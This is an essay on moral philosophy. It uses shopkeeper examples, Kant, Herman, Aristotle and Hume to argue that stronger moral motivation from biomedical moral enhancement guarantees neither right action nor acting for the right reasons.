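# Acting for the right reasons and acting from good dispositions: why stronger moral motivation does not guarantee sound action

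## Right acts, motives, reasons and moral enhancement

Moral philosophers separate doing the right thing from doing it for the right reasons. The separation bears on whom people praise and how they bring up their children, and since 2008 it has also run through a debate about whether drugs and other biomedical means could make people morally better. A very small act is enough to show it. A girl of six buys a loaf with a banknote. She cannot yet count change, so the shopkeeper could keep back a coin without her noticing, and instead hands over the exact sum. Suppose three shopkeepers do this on the same morning. Arthur fears for his reputation, because parents talk and a shop that cheats children loses trade. Beth is fond of children and would hate to see this one go home short. Clara sees that the money is the girl's. (All three descend from the honest shopkeeper whom Immanuel Kant described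 in 1785.)

Someone watching through the window would see the same thing three times, but there are four questions to ask about it, and their answers may differ.

On most views, the act was right in all three shops, because the girl got what the shop owed her. Arthur's motive, fear for his trade, is no vice, but nobody would call it a moral merit, whereas Beth's fondness for children and Clara's concern for what belongs to whom are both good motives in a shopkeeper. Clara also acted for the right reasons, and Arthur did not. It is less clear whether Beth did, because although the girl's welfare moves her and certainly matters morally, it may not be what made the exact sum the right one.

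Any of the three might act wrongly in other cases. Arthur becomes unreliable as soon as no parent could find out. Beth might short-change a rude old man, or give a favourite child a coin that belongs to her business partner. Clara may know whose money it is but keep the coin because her rent is due, and if someone leaves an unmarked envelope of cash on the counter, she may misjudge whose it is.

### Reasons, motives and credit

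A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent notices it. This wording follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most if not all philosophers who now write on the topic distinguish normative reasons from the reasons that move people to act. Normative reasons are *pro tanto*, which means that other reasons can outweigh them. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, but if it will embarrass someone at the table, that is a reason not to. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought to keep quiet, even though the joke's being funny is still a reason to tell it.

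A motivating reason is the consideration an agent actually acts on. The encyclopedia's example is a British finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it, and an honest minister may act for exactly that reason. A corrupt minister introduces the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She does what the normative reasons favour, but her motivating reason is not one of them.

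Her conduct still has moral conformity, which means doing what the moral reasons favour, whatever the motive. The conduct of a driver who slows down outside a school only because of the speed camera also has moral conformity.

A right-making feature is a fact that makes an action right, such as that it relieves someone's pain. The twentieth-century British philosopher W. D. Ross described moral reasons in roughly this way, as features that make an act obligatory when no other duty conflicts with it. Many facts favour a right act without making it right. Arthur has a prudent reason to be careful at the till, because a parent may count the girl's coins again. But giving her the exact change is right because the money belongs to her, and it would be right even if she had no parents.

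The clause "whether or not the agent notices it" has some odd results. Judith Thomson imagined a person who comes home and flips the light switch, which, by a freak coincidence nobody could have foreseen, sets off a small flash of lightning next door and badly burns the neighbour. If normative reasons are facts, the person had a strong reason not to touch the switch. Some philosophers find this hard to accept and count as reasons only facts the agent knows or could find out. Others allow two senses of "ought", one relative to all the facts and one relative to what the agent knows, and tie blame to the second. Either way, a person can have nothing wrong with her motives and still do what the facts counted against.

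A disposition is a lasting tendency to feel, notice, choose or act in certain ways in certain circumstances. A good host, for instance, tends to notice the guest who has nobody to talk to. A sentiment is an emotional disposition towards others, such as sympathy, an aversion to harming people, or Beth's fondness for children.

It is easy to slide from a sentiment to a reason, and a good deal of the later argument turns on not doing so. Beth's fondness is a state of Beth. Her motivating reason is what she has in view when she counts out the coins, namely that the girl will be upset if she goes home short. The fondness explains why this thought weighs with her. Another person might have the same thought and not care, and Beth on another day might have the same fondness and attend to something else, for example how nice it would be if the girl smiled at her. (Some philosophers do class motivating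 reasons as mental states. That usage makes it harder to say what Beth and Clara disagree about, since both are in some caring state of mind.)

Moral worth, finally, is the credit an agent deserves for a right action because of why she did it. Clara's act has moral worth and Arthur's lacks it, although both serve the girl equally well. Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher who has written on moral enhancement since the debate began, distinguishes moral worth from moral desirability in *The Morality of Moral Neuroenhancement* (2015). The *desirability* of a trait or motive depends on the reasons anyone has to promote it, while its *worth* depends on how far its owner merits praise. The two often go together but need not. A town benefits from having shopkeepers who like children, which is a reason to encourage the liking, but this doesn't settle whether Beth deserves credit for the change.

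### What moral enhancement would alter

In bioethics, "enhancement" has a narrower meaning than the everyday sense of improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard definition as the use of biomedical means to improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Such interventions change particular traits and leave the rest of the person as it was, so they involve trade-offs. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person becomes more altruistic but less able to look after herself.

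Moral enhancement, taken broadly, is any intervention meant to improve a person's moral motives, character, capacities or conduct. The definition is broad because researchers disagree about what the term covers. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 publications that had appeared since 2008 and found disagreement over whether a change in behaviour is enough to count as moral enhancement. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, introduce a scoping review by Ana Iltis and three co-authors, who still find no shared definition and a field far from consensus.

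Two definitions have nevertheless shaped most of the argument, and the more careful one concerns motives. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) proposes that a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that she can reasonably expect to give her morally better future motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. By a motive he means a psychological state or process that will cause a person to act if no other motive opposes it. He compares whole sets of motives, so an enhancement may make one motive worse if the rest improve enough. The definition requires reasonable expectation rather than success, since otherwise nobody could tell in advance whether a given pill was an enhancement. It doesn't restrict the means, so a person could meet it by reflection alone.

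Douglas explicitly does not claim that enhancement will improve the person as a whole, her character or her conduct. He also tries to stay neutral on what makes a motive good, since philosophers disagree about whether this depends on its consequences, the virtue it belongs to or the acts it prompts. He therefore picks changes that nearly everyone would welcome, which are reductions in what he calls counter-moral emotions, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Either may be a bad motive in itself, and either can also interfere with good ones, as when racial aversion skews the judgement of someone trying to weigh two people's claims fairly. Even so, a burst of aggression may be the right response for a bystander who sees one person attack another in the street.

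Which motives are better also varies from person to person. Douglas points out that the best motive may be legal reasoning for a judge and love for a parent. More sympathy may improve someone who feels little of it, but probably not someone already overwhelmed by it. This suggests that more moral feeling does not always put a person in a better moral state.

Ingmar Persson of Gothenburg and Julian Savulescu of Oxford want humanity to become morally better by whatever means work, including biological ones. They think that technology has advanced faster than human moral psychology, which evolved in small groups with simple tools, and that a great many people will soon have access to weapons that could end all worthwhile life. They also think that harming people is far easier than benefiting them. Any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but hardly any driver will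 get the chance to save as many. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) name two dispositions as central, altruism and a sense of justice or fairness.

Altruism in their sense combines empathy, the capacity to imagine vividly what it is like to be someone else, with sympathetic concern that the other person should feel good and not suffer. Both are necessary, because empathy alone might just make someone better at cruelty. They cite the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's observation that backstabbing and social exclusion depend on reading other people's minds.

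The sense of justice is harder to pin down. *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* follows Persson and Savulescu's own explanation and interprets it as a desire to do what one thinks just. If that is right, enhancing the sense of justice strengthens this desire without changing the belief about what is just. In a later passage, cited in *Rage against the authority machines*, Persson and Savulescu likewise require a moral enhancer to strengthen a person's disposition to try to do what she thinks she morally ought to do. They do not require it to improve her judgment about what she ought to do. With a stronger sense of justice, Clara would resist the coin when the rent is due, but she would be no better at working out who owns the envelope on the counter.

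In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) accept that moral action requires more than motivation. They focus mainly on weakness of will. A man may be convinced that he ought to help the global poor and feel some sympathy for them, yet spend the money on himself because his sympathy is too weak. They argue that strengthening it would make him more likely to do what he already believes he should. They add that sympathy is often misdirected towards nearby suffering at the expense of distant suffering, so it must be combined with sound judgement about what is best all things considered.

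Some other proposals aim to change only behaviour, not motives or dispositions. Several European and North American jurisdictions use testosterone-lowering drugs to prevent sex offenders from reoffending, and Douglas's 2015 survey treats this as a plausible case of medicine used to improve conduct. A man taking such a drug may still hold all his old opinions and care no more about other people. Persson and Savulescu imagine a brain mechanism that intervenes only to block a person's wrong decisions. They deny that it is moral enhancement, because it does not strengthen the motivation to do right.

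Others would improve people's capacities. An intervention might weaken cognitive biases, or help a person vividly imagine how her actions will affect others, and so improve her conduct without instilling any particular feeling or desire. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* favours aids that help people recognise and respond to moral reasons for themselves over interventions that promise to give them better motives immediately. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* defines moral enhancement as an intervention that makes an agent more likely to consider someone else's welfare in some situation, without making her less likely to do so in another situation or towards another person. The second condition is demanding, since a drug that made Beth fonder of children but more impatient with old men would fail it.

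### Drugs, incentives and arguments

The means of moral enhancement matter as well as the target. Douglas's survey distinguishes three routes. One can change a person's surroundings, for example by offering rewards or threatening punishment. One can engage her deliberation through argument, reflection or discussion. Or one can alter her brain states directly, with a drug or with electrical or magnetic stimulation, without doing either of those things. A direct intervention, then, alters feelings or desires without engaging the person's deliberation. A good argument must also affect the brain if it is to change anyone's conduct, but it does so through the person's own consideration of reasons.

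Arthur could come to care about children in any of these ways. A friend might ask him how he would have felt at six, and he might think it over and be ashamed. The town might start a prize for the kindest shop, and he might come to like the habit of earning it, or he might take a pill. His feeling could be equally strong in each case, but only the friend's question gave him something to think about.

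Education falls partly on each side of this line. A small child learns to share long before she can follow an argument for sharing, and her parents rely on praise, example and repetition. In Jennifer Lockhart's Aristotelian account, as summarised by Cherry and Fan, people acquire virtue by repeating certain actions with the appropriate feelings of pleasure and pain, while others discuss with them why those feelings and choices are fitting. So upbringing includes both training of the feelings, which a drug might also affect, and discussion of reasons, which a drug does not provide. When critics of direct intervention praise education, their argument relies mainly on the discussion of reasons.

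How a person acquired a motive does not by itself determine how good the motive is. Douglas asks us to imagine a neo-Nazi who goes to an antisemitic rally, is sickened by his fellow protesters and impressed by the conduct of the Jewish onlookers, and goes home with much less hatred. His motives for going were racist, but the motives he left with were better. This seems right about motives, and it refutes the idea that a pill taken for a poor reason can only have poor results. The example shows less about moral worth, because the man saw how each side behaved, and what he saw was a reason to reconsider.

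Defenders of direct intervention think that education and argument leave a gap that nothing else has closed. Persson and Savulescu observe that moral improvement since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with technical progress. They explain that being good takes not only knowledge of what is good but also motivation strong enough to overcome selfishness, favouritism towards kin, and fear of strangers. John Harris, the most persistent critic of their programme, puts far more trust in reasoning and education. It is also unresolved whether the drugs would work. Persson and Savulescu said in 2011 that the techniques were not imminent, and Specker and colleagues complained three years later that many participants in the debate overrated what was feasible.

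### Two claims about stronger motivation

A fourth shopkeeper, Dennis, has cheated children for years and stops when a camera is installed over his till. His motive hasn't changed, since he wanted to stay out of trouble before and still does. Arthur, who always gave the right change, continues to do so after taking the pill that makes him fond of children. Most people would consider his new motive better, but his reason is now that the girl would be sad to lose a coin, which is still not that the coins are hers. An evaluation of behaviour alone would show success with Dennis and no effect on Arthur, while an evaluation of motives would show improvement only in Arthur. If the test were whether either man now acts because the money is the girl's, both would fail.

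The example is a little unfair to Persson and Savulescu. They say that enhancement would give people a capacity to feel more sympathy "in response to reasons for it", and deny that it would produce waves of feeling unconnected to anything. The pill would then make Arthur more responsive to something real that he had been ignoring, the girl's prospective distress. His motivating reason would change along with his feeling. Whether the new reason is the *right* one depends on whether right reasons are the features that make an act right or the thought that the act is right, and philosophers disagree about this.

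Two claims are at issue. Claim A is that stronger moral motivation does not guarantee right action. Claim B is that even when an agent acts rightly, stronger moral motivation does not guarantee that they acted for the right reasons.

Claim A has few outright opponents. Douglas allows that better motives may sometimes lead a person to harm others, for instance when a proper desire to help has unforeseen bad effects. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) says that his opponents now distinguish enhancement that ensures moral improvement from enhancement that merely makes people more motivated to be moral. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, greater empathy may improve conduct within a group but make retaliation against outsiders harsher. Claim A would be trivial if it rested only on freak accidents like Thomson's light switch, because no improvement of any kind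 protects against those. It becomes interesting if strong moral feeling systematically leads people to act wrongly even when they have the relevant facts or could easily get them. Even then, it does not refute Persson and Savulescu, who promise that enhanced people would act rightly more often, not that they would always do so.

Claim B is more contentious. Persson and Savulescu expect morally enhanced people to act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today. This is a fair reply to the fear they were addressing, that such people would become mindless robots. But they offer little support for it, and it does not follow from their definition, because a stronger disposition to do what one thinks one ought to do does not determine why one thinks so. Lockhart, by contrast, holds that people engineered to always act in accordance with virtue would not be virtuous. Lebkuecher, Hornewer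 and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Why Moral Bioenhancement Cannot Reliably Produce Virtue* that existing interventions can influence behaviour and dispositions but cannot reliably produce virtue.

The two claims are independent. Suppose a pill extended Beth's affection to every customer, including rude old men, and that affection always led her to give the exact change. Claim A would then have no force in her shop, but it would still be an open question whether she hands over the coins because they belong to the customer. Clara has the opposite problem. She may give the envelope on the counter to the wrong person precisely because she cares that people should have what is theirs.

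## Good dispositions and what they leave open

Philosophers doubted that kindness was enough to ensure sound action long before anyone proposed increasing it with a drug. The best-known version of this doubt is in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He begins by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. He argues that courage, resolve, moderation and self-control serve many good purposes, but each can do great harm in someone whose will is bad, and a calm villain is more dangerous than one who panics. These traits can serve bad purposes because they help a person carry out any purpose. Sympathy, which Kant discusses a few pages later through a series of cases, looks different because it seems to bring a good purpose with it.

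### The shopkeeper and the friend of humanity

Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, so a child pays no more than anyone else. His customers get honest service, but Kant sees no ground for concluding that he acts from principles of honesty, since, like Arthur, he profits from a reputation for fair dealing. Kant regards self-interest as the easy case, so he also assumes that the shopkeeper feels no particular affection for his customers. Most people can tell honesty from prudent pricing, but it is much harder to tell whether someone acts from duty when they already want to do what duty requires, and want it for no further purpose.

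Kant calls such a want an immediate inclination. His first example is staying alive, which he considers a duty and which nearly everyone also wants to do. In his view, the care most people take to stay alive therefore has no moral content. He thinks it does have moral content when a man in hopeless grief longs to die but keeps himself alive only because he ought to.

Kant next considers the friend of humanity, who is so sympathetic that he enjoys spreading happiness, without any motive of vanity or profit. Kant finds such people amiable and agrees that their help conforms to duty, but he denies that it has true moral worth. He ranks their inclination with the love of honour, which leads people to serve the public when doing so happens to win honour. Such conduct, Kant writes, deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem".

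Kant then supposes that grief clouds the same man's mind, so that other people's troubles no longer touch him, though he still has the means to help. If he now "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" and helps because it is his duty, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant also describes a man who is cold by temperament, patient with his own sufferings and inclined to expect the same patience of others. When this man helps from duty, he shows a worth of character that Kant ranks far above a good-natured temperament.

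Kant's friend of humanity might give a beggar the same sum before and after grief takes away his sympathy. His grief lets an observer see whether he had any other motive sufficient for giving. If he stops giving once he stops feeling sympathy, his giving depended on that feeling all along. Kant introduces this series of examples by remarking that obstacles make duty shine more brightly, which suggests that he uses the grief to reveal a motive and is not recommending it as a state in which to help people.

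Kant objects that sympathy is only contingently connected to duty; he doesn't accuse it of being disguised selfishness. An inclination produces what duty requires only "when it fortunately encounters" the right object. In the preface he makes the same objection to every motive other than the moral law. Such a motive's agreement with the law is "only contingent and precarious", because it will now and then produce lawful actions but more often unlawful ones. Kant gives no evidence for "more often", and the claim is probably false of sympathy, since kind people seem on the whole to do more good than harm by their kindness. But his objection doesn't depend on that claim. Even if sympathy nearly always leads to the right act, that is because the people who arouse it are nearly always people one ought to help, not because the feeling is sensitive to whether one ought to help them.

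Kant's example of the false promise shows how acting from duty differs from acting from prudence. A man in difficulty considers making a promise that he doesn't intend to keep. If only prudence holds him back, he has to work out the likely effects of the lie, and sometimes he will find that lying would benefit him. A man held back by duty asks instead whether he could will that everyone in difficulty make such promises, and sees that nobody would then believe them. His question concerns the act rather than his chances of getting away with it, so a better opportunity to deceive does not change the answer. One can doubt that asking Kant's question always leads to the right act and still accept his point about motives.

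In a footnote, Kant recalls that Johann Georg Sulzer, a member of the Prussian Academy of Sciences, had asked him why moral teaching achieves so little even when people find it convincing. Kant answers that teachers spoil their lessons by trying to strengthen them with every motive for goodness they can find. In his view, someone moved by a mixture of feelings and principles will waver, and the mixture may lead him to good by chance but often leads him to evil. Kant thinks that the plain story of an upright act, done under great temptation and with no hope of reward, would move even fairly young children more. He cites only common observation to support this claim.

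### Stolen art and the wish to help

Kant says that sympathy can be misdirected, but he gives no example. The American philosopher Barbara Herman gives one in *On the Value of Acting From the Motive of Duty* (1981). A sympathetic person sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum, and at once wants to help. The load is stolen art, so the same feeling that would lead him to help a neighbour move a sofa leads him to help with a theft.

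Herman concludes that a moral motive must give a person an interest in whether her actions are right. When she then acts rightly, it is no accident, because rightness is one of the things she cared about. The shopkeeper lacks this interest, since he would cheat if he could get away with it. The sympathetic man is not selfish, but his wish to help does not depend on whether helping is right.

An obvious objection is that the man didn't know about the theft. A philosophy teacher at Pomona College, in notes for a class on Herman's paper, argues that motivation and knowledge are separate, so any motive can lead a person astray. A student gave the example of a donor who thinks he has a duty to send famine aid, and sends so much that he wipes out farming in the country he meant to help. The teacher adds that people have done horrible things because they thought duty required them. If Herman's example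 shows only that a good motive and a false belief can together produce a wrong act, it is as much an objection to acting from duty as to acting from sympathy.

Whether the example shows more depends on what the helper knows. If the thief wears a removal firm's uniform, carries a forged delivery note and works in the middle of the afternoon, then, as in Thomson's light switch case, the helper's motive is not to blame. Clara, who cares about what belongs to whom, would have helped carry the crate too.

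Suppose instead that it is midnight, the corner of a gilt frame shows under a blanket, and the man is glancing up and down the road. The helper sees all this but thinks nothing of it, because he is attending to how heavy the thing looks. He is still ignorant, but now partly because of his motive. Sympathy draws his attention to the other man's strain and does not prompt him to wonder who owns the frame. Clara would wonder at once. A student in the Pomona class similarly argued that someone who badly wants to do right will put effort into finding out what is right, and the teacher admitted that he had trouble answering this. But effort does not guarantee success, and the famine donor may have read every report he could find.

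Finally, suppose the thief tells the helper what is in the crate and asks for a hand anyway because his back hurts. The helper has no false belief, and the thief is still in pain. If the helper walks away or calls the police, something other than his sympathy for the thief has stopped him. A person's visible strain arouses that sympathy whether helping is right or wrong. So giving the helper more facts will not correct his conduct unless he also cares about those facts.

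This bears mainly on Claim A, that stronger moral motivation does not guarantee right action. Claim B, about acting for the right reasons, needs a different case. In a town with no thieves, the helper would never go wrong, but by Herman's standard he would still fall short because he has no interest in whether helping is right. That verdict is less compelling, because when a neighbour struggles with her own sofa, her struggle is part of what makes helping her right, and it is what moves him. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, and Julia Markovits would count that in his favour, since they tie moral worth to the reasons that make an act right and do not require the helper to think about rightness.

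### Aristotle on natural and full virtue

More than two thousand years before Kant, Aristotle distinguished doing a just act from acting as a just person does, without appealing to a special motive of duty. In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that people become just by doing just acts, then considers the objection that they must already be just to do them. He replies that a person can write a grammatical sentence by chance or because someone else told him what to write, but he is a grammarian only if he writes it from his own knowledge of grammar.

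He sets three further conditions for virtue. The agent must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character.

Arthur knows what he is doing at the till and chooses to do it, but for the sake of his trade. A man who hands in a lost wallet because the sun is out and he is in a good mood may fail the character condition. The midnight helper knows that he is helping a man with a load, but not that he is helping him steal. Beth's case is harder to classify. If she would have been just as content to keep the coin and give the girl a sweet, as long as the girl went home happy, she did not choose the exact change for its own sake.

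Aristotle returns to temperament in *Book 6*. Some people seem fair, brave or moderate from birth, and he calls these inborn tendencies natural virtue. He says that children and wild animals have them too, but that without reason they are plainly harmful, just as a strong body moving without sight may stumble badly. The body's strength is not itself a fault, though a stronger body falls harder. Aristotle does not discuss making the body stronger, but it is hard to see how that would help if it still could not see. When a person acquires understanding, his state remains much like what it was but becomes virtue in the strict sense.

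The understanding Aristotle has in mind is practical wisdom, which some translators call prudence. It is the ability to see what to do in particular circumstances with a view to living well. He contrasts it with cleverness, the skill of achieving whatever end one happens to have, which an embezzler may possess to a high degree. Practical wisdom also requires good ends, which come from good character, so character and practical wisdom depend on each other. Earlier in the same book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that intellect by itself moves nothing and that good action takes both intellect and character, so on his view clear thinking cannot replace good feeling.

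A person can also have one natural virtue without another, so a man may be born generous and cowardly. Aristotle thinks that no one can have one full virtue without the others, because each requires practical wisdom, which brings all of them with it. This is more plausible than it first sounds, since judging how much to give a beggar requires knowing what one owes one's creditors, and so a person can't be fully generous without understanding justice. Beth's warmth towards small girls and her impatience with rude old men are typical of natural virtue.

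Aristotle's virtuous person is a possible objection to the distinction between acting for the right reasons and acting from good dispositions. Her disposition leads her to both the right act and the right reasons for it, so at least one good disposition leaves nothing open. But this is only because Aristotle includes the grasp of reasons in the disposition. He defines virtue as a disposition to choose as a person of practical wisdom would. A woman who is generous in this sense notices who needs money, whether the money is hers to give, and when a gift would humiliate the person who gets it. Without those abilities, she would have only an urge to give.

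The word "generosity" can mean the urge to give or the full virtue, which combines that urge with sound judgement. That good dispositions lead to right action is nearly true by definition for the full virtue, but it does not follow for the urge alone. Altruism in Persson and Savulescu's sense, empathy together with sympathetic concern, is closer to the urge, or natural virtue. They seem to recognise this when they say that sympathy has to go together with sound judgement.

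### Hume, and the coldness of the dutiful helper

David Hume would have disputed Kant's starting point, because he thought the basic virtuous motives were natural sentiments such as benevolence and a parent's love. Carter (2017), in *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement*, quotes Hume's remark that "reason alone can never produce any action". On this view, the helper can work out by reasoning that the crate holds stolen pictures, but reasoning alone can't make him care.

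In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume also argues that the sense of duty cannot be the original moral motive. When people praise an action, they treat it as a sign of the motive behind it, so the action gets its virtue from the motive. If that motive were regard for the action's virtue, the action would have to be virtuous before it had the motive that makes it virtuous, which is circular. Some other motive must therefore come first, and human nature has to supply it. For example, people blame a father who neglects his child because his neglect shows a lack of natural affection. A person who notices such a lack in himself may hate himself for it and do the act out of duty, either to acquire the feeling by practice or to hide from himself that he lacks it. On this view, Kant's cold benefactor is at best still acquiring the motive that would make his actions virtuous.

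Hume's charge of circularity holds only if an act's motive is what makes it right. For Kant, rightness depends instead on whether everyone could act on the same principle, and on most views giving exact change in Arthur's shop was right whatever his motive. Someone who acts "because it is right" is then responding to a rightness that doesn't depend on that motive. Hume's argument is stronger where the feeling is part of what one person owes another. For example, a father who plays with his daughter only out of duty fails to give her some of what she needs.

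Hume also has a better answer to the stolen art than Herman's example suggests. A student in the Pomona College class pointed out that Hume counts justice, including respect for property, as an artificial virtue, which rests on conventions that benefit everybody. People approve of it because they sympathise with the public interest as well as with individuals. Hume's sympathetic person would therefore feel for both the museum and its visitors and the man with the bad back. The teacher accepted that sympathy sometimes leads people astray, but denied that the example proves Herman's point.

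This is a fair reply to Herman, though it changes what "sympathy" means. The helper's first impulse is to help the man in front of him. To take the absent visitors into account, he has to think of them and not discount them for being out of sight. Hume accepts this, and says that people correct their sentiments by taking up a steady and general point of view. A sentiment corrected in this way varies with facts such as who owns the picture. It is still entirely a feeling, but it is closer to Aristotle's full virtue than to the impulse at the back door.

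The Pomona teacher adds, on Hume's behalf, that caring about people is a way of finding out what to do. Some people coldly apply a rule where a sympathetic person would have seen that it should bend. A clerk who shuts the counter at exactly five o'clock, in front of a woman who has run there with her dying father's papers, may have a perfectly good sense of duty but miss a reason that a kinder person would have noticed.

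Many readers have the simpler complaint that Kant's dutiful helper seems a worse person than the kind one. Herman herself is troubled that Kant seems to prefer a resentful good deed to an affectionate one. The Pomona teacher imagines getting help from someone who rolls his eyes and grits his teeth, and says one would avoid asking him again. Aristotle would agree with the teacher. He thinks a person who does the right thing but dislikes doing it is self-controlled rather than virtuous, because a virtuous person takes pleasure in it.

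Kant's grieving man is numb, but he helps people anyway. Part of this complaint assumes that he resents them, a detail that readers have added. Kant also has a reason to want a motive that survives numbness. Discussing the biblical instruction to love one's neighbour, he says that nobody can love on command, but anyone can be told to help, even someone who feels a strong dislike. Such a motive is valuable to a beggar, who still gets his supper when his benefactor feels nothing.

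A harder question is whether duty must be the only motive for an action to have moral worth. People often have several motives at once, as when someone tells a friend the truth both because she likes him and because she ought to. If duty must be the only motive, moral worth must be very rare. Richard Henson suggested that Kant had two notions of moral worth, only one of which requires that no inclination contribute to the action. According to *Kant on duty in the groundwork*, Henson holds that duty need only have been sufficient by itself to produce the action, while Herman holds that it must be the primary motive.

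Herman explains this by treating duty mostly as a limiting condition, a limit on what a person's other motives may lead her to do. A wish to economise works similarly. It doesn't make anyone want a car, but it rules out an expensive one when a cheaper one would do. Duty likewise lets a person act from affection when the act is permissible and stops her when it would be wrong. Unlike thrift, duty can also move a person without any other motive, as it does the grieving man. On this reading, the friend of humanity could keep all his warmth and would still put down the crate.

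This picture is attractive, but it may not be Kant's. Noa Latham objects that it makes no sense to say that someone has several motives yet acts on only one, and concludes that readers must take the text at face value, so that an action has moral worth only if duty is the sole motive. The passage about the grieving man favours Latham, since the man's action first has moral worth once his inclination is gone. The Pomona teacher thinks Herman shows how duty can coexist with other motives, but not that Kant would rank the affectionate helper as high as the grudging one.

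Kant's later writings are warmer toward sympathy. Carter gathers passages from the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797–98) in which Kant tells people to cultivate their sympathetic feelings, for example by seeking out the places where the poorest live. Scholars disagree about what this sympathy is for. Maria de Lourdes Borges thinks it supplies motivation when respect for duty is too weak, Marcia Baron thinks it helps people see how best to do their duty, and Lara Denis thinks it does some of both. Borges compares the visits to a medical student getting used to blood before she begins surgery. But she also maintains that, for Kant, these feelings don't show which action suits which situation, so reason must decide when to act on them.

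### How to test a disposition

To assess any disposition, we need to know whether it includes sensitivity to what makes acts right or only usually leads to right acts. Calling it a feeling or a principle does not settle this. Hume's corrected sympathy may well include that sensitivity, while the clerk's sense of duty lacks much of it.

One way to test whether a disposition is sensitive to what matters morally is to keep whatever arouses it and change the morally relevant facts. A man strains as hard under his own piano as under the museum's picture. If the helper learns whose picture it is and lifts just as willingly, his wish to help is not sensitive to ownership. One can also keep the morally relevant facts and remove what arouses the disposition. The rude old man lacks the girl's charm, but his change belongs to him just as hers belonged to her. Beth need not like him as much as she liked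 the girl, but if she is sensitive to what makes giving exact change right, she will count it out for him too.

Whether someone has a good disposition seldom has a plain yes or no answer, since a person may be very sensitive to other people's distress and hardly at all to what belongs to them. An observer also cannot tell from conduct alone. If Arthur believed that some parent was always watching, he would give the exact change to the girl, the old man and anyone else who came in, but he would still be doing it because of the parents. Kant thought that people could not be certain even of their own motives, because what he called "the dear self" is so often behind their best actions.

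## What it is to act for the right reasons

Even if Arthur, Beth and Clara could all report their motives with complete accuracy, we would still need to know which of those motives count as the right reasons. Philosophers have two main answers. Some hold that the right reasons are the facts that make the act right, such as the fact that the coins belong to the girl. Others hold that the right reason is simply that the act is right. Both camps agree that a person earns moral worth only when it is no accident that she did the right thing, and each argues that the other's answer gives credit to people who did the right thing by accident.

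### Right by accident

Arthur counts out exact change with care for the sake of his trade, but it is an accident that the act he chose is also the right one. Arpaly argues that this would still be an accident in a world where an invisible hand always made the profitable act the right one, so she rejects the explanation that the profit motive is unreliable and will sooner or later favour cheating. She compares a shopkeeper in that world to someone who reads Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal, and so picks a very good novel for a reason that has nothing to do with what makes it good.

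A person can also act from a kind motive and still do the right thing only by accident. In *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, Singh describes Dora, who goes to a concert because misleading evidence has convinced her that the proceeds will go to charity. Going is the right thing to do because she promised a friend she would come, but she has forgotten the promise. At the concert she is dismayed to learn that the proceeds won't go to charity, then sees her friend and remembers.

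Singh allows that Dora deserves credit for her generosity, which is admirable in anyone, but not for doing the right thing, because her generosity had no connection with why going was right. He compares her with a person whose well-founded belief is true only by luck, such as someone who reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Dora is probably the plainest case for Claim B, that stronger moral motivation does not guarantee acting for the right reasons. A more generous Dora would go to more concerts, but she would still have kept this promise by accident.

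### Two accounts

One view, here called the features account, is that the right reasons for an act are the features that make it right. Arpaly defended this view in 2002 and again in her book *Unprincipled Virtue*. She holds that people are praiseworthy for doing the right thing when they do it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, similarly requires the agent's motivating reasons to coincide with the reasons that morally justify the act. A woman who visits a friend in hospital because he is lonely meets this standard if his loneliness makes the visit right. She need not think of the visit as a duty. Markovits even accepts that someone with no beliefs about right and wrong could perform acts with moral worth.

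In *Moral Worth: Having it Both Ways* (2020), Jessica Isserow explains two details of the account. First, the agent must care for its own sake about the feature that makes the act right. A colleague who visits the lonely man because lonely people are grateful, and his gratitude may be useful, doesn't meet this condition, because the colleague cares about the man's loneliness only as a means to something else. Second, the agent need not know the correct theory of ethics. A man who runs into a burning house because a child will otherwise die acts for a moral reason on any plausible theory, whether the theory is ultimately about happiness or respect for persons.

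Beth was thinking of how upset the girl would be. On the features account, if giving the exact sum was right only because the money was the girl's, Beth did not act for the reason that made it right. The girl's distress is real and counts in favour of giving her the coin, so Beth still did better than Dora, whose charitable reason was not true. Someone who thinks the distress and the ownership both help to make the act right would give Beth at least some credit.

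On the rival view, the rightness account, the act's rightness must itself move the agent. Philosophers often say that she must want to do the right thing *de dicto*, that is, to do whatever is right, under that description. Someone who wants to visit a lonely friend wants to do something that is in fact right, but she may never think of it as right.

In Paulina Sliwa's 2016 account, both concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the act is right must motivate the act. The knowledge condition deals with people who care about doing right but are badly mistaken about what it involves. Sliwa's example is a bureaucrat like Adolf Eichmann, who thinks that morality requires unquestioning obedience. If his superior ordered something decent, he would do it out of a wish to do right, but that wish would lead him to the right act only because of his superior's whim.

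In Arpaly's example of the Extremist, Ron badly wants to kill Tamara. He sees nothing wrong with killing people in general but believes it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew, and he leaves her alone because he wants to do what is right. Although he wants to do right and correctly believes that killing her would be wrong, it still seems an accident that he acts well, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

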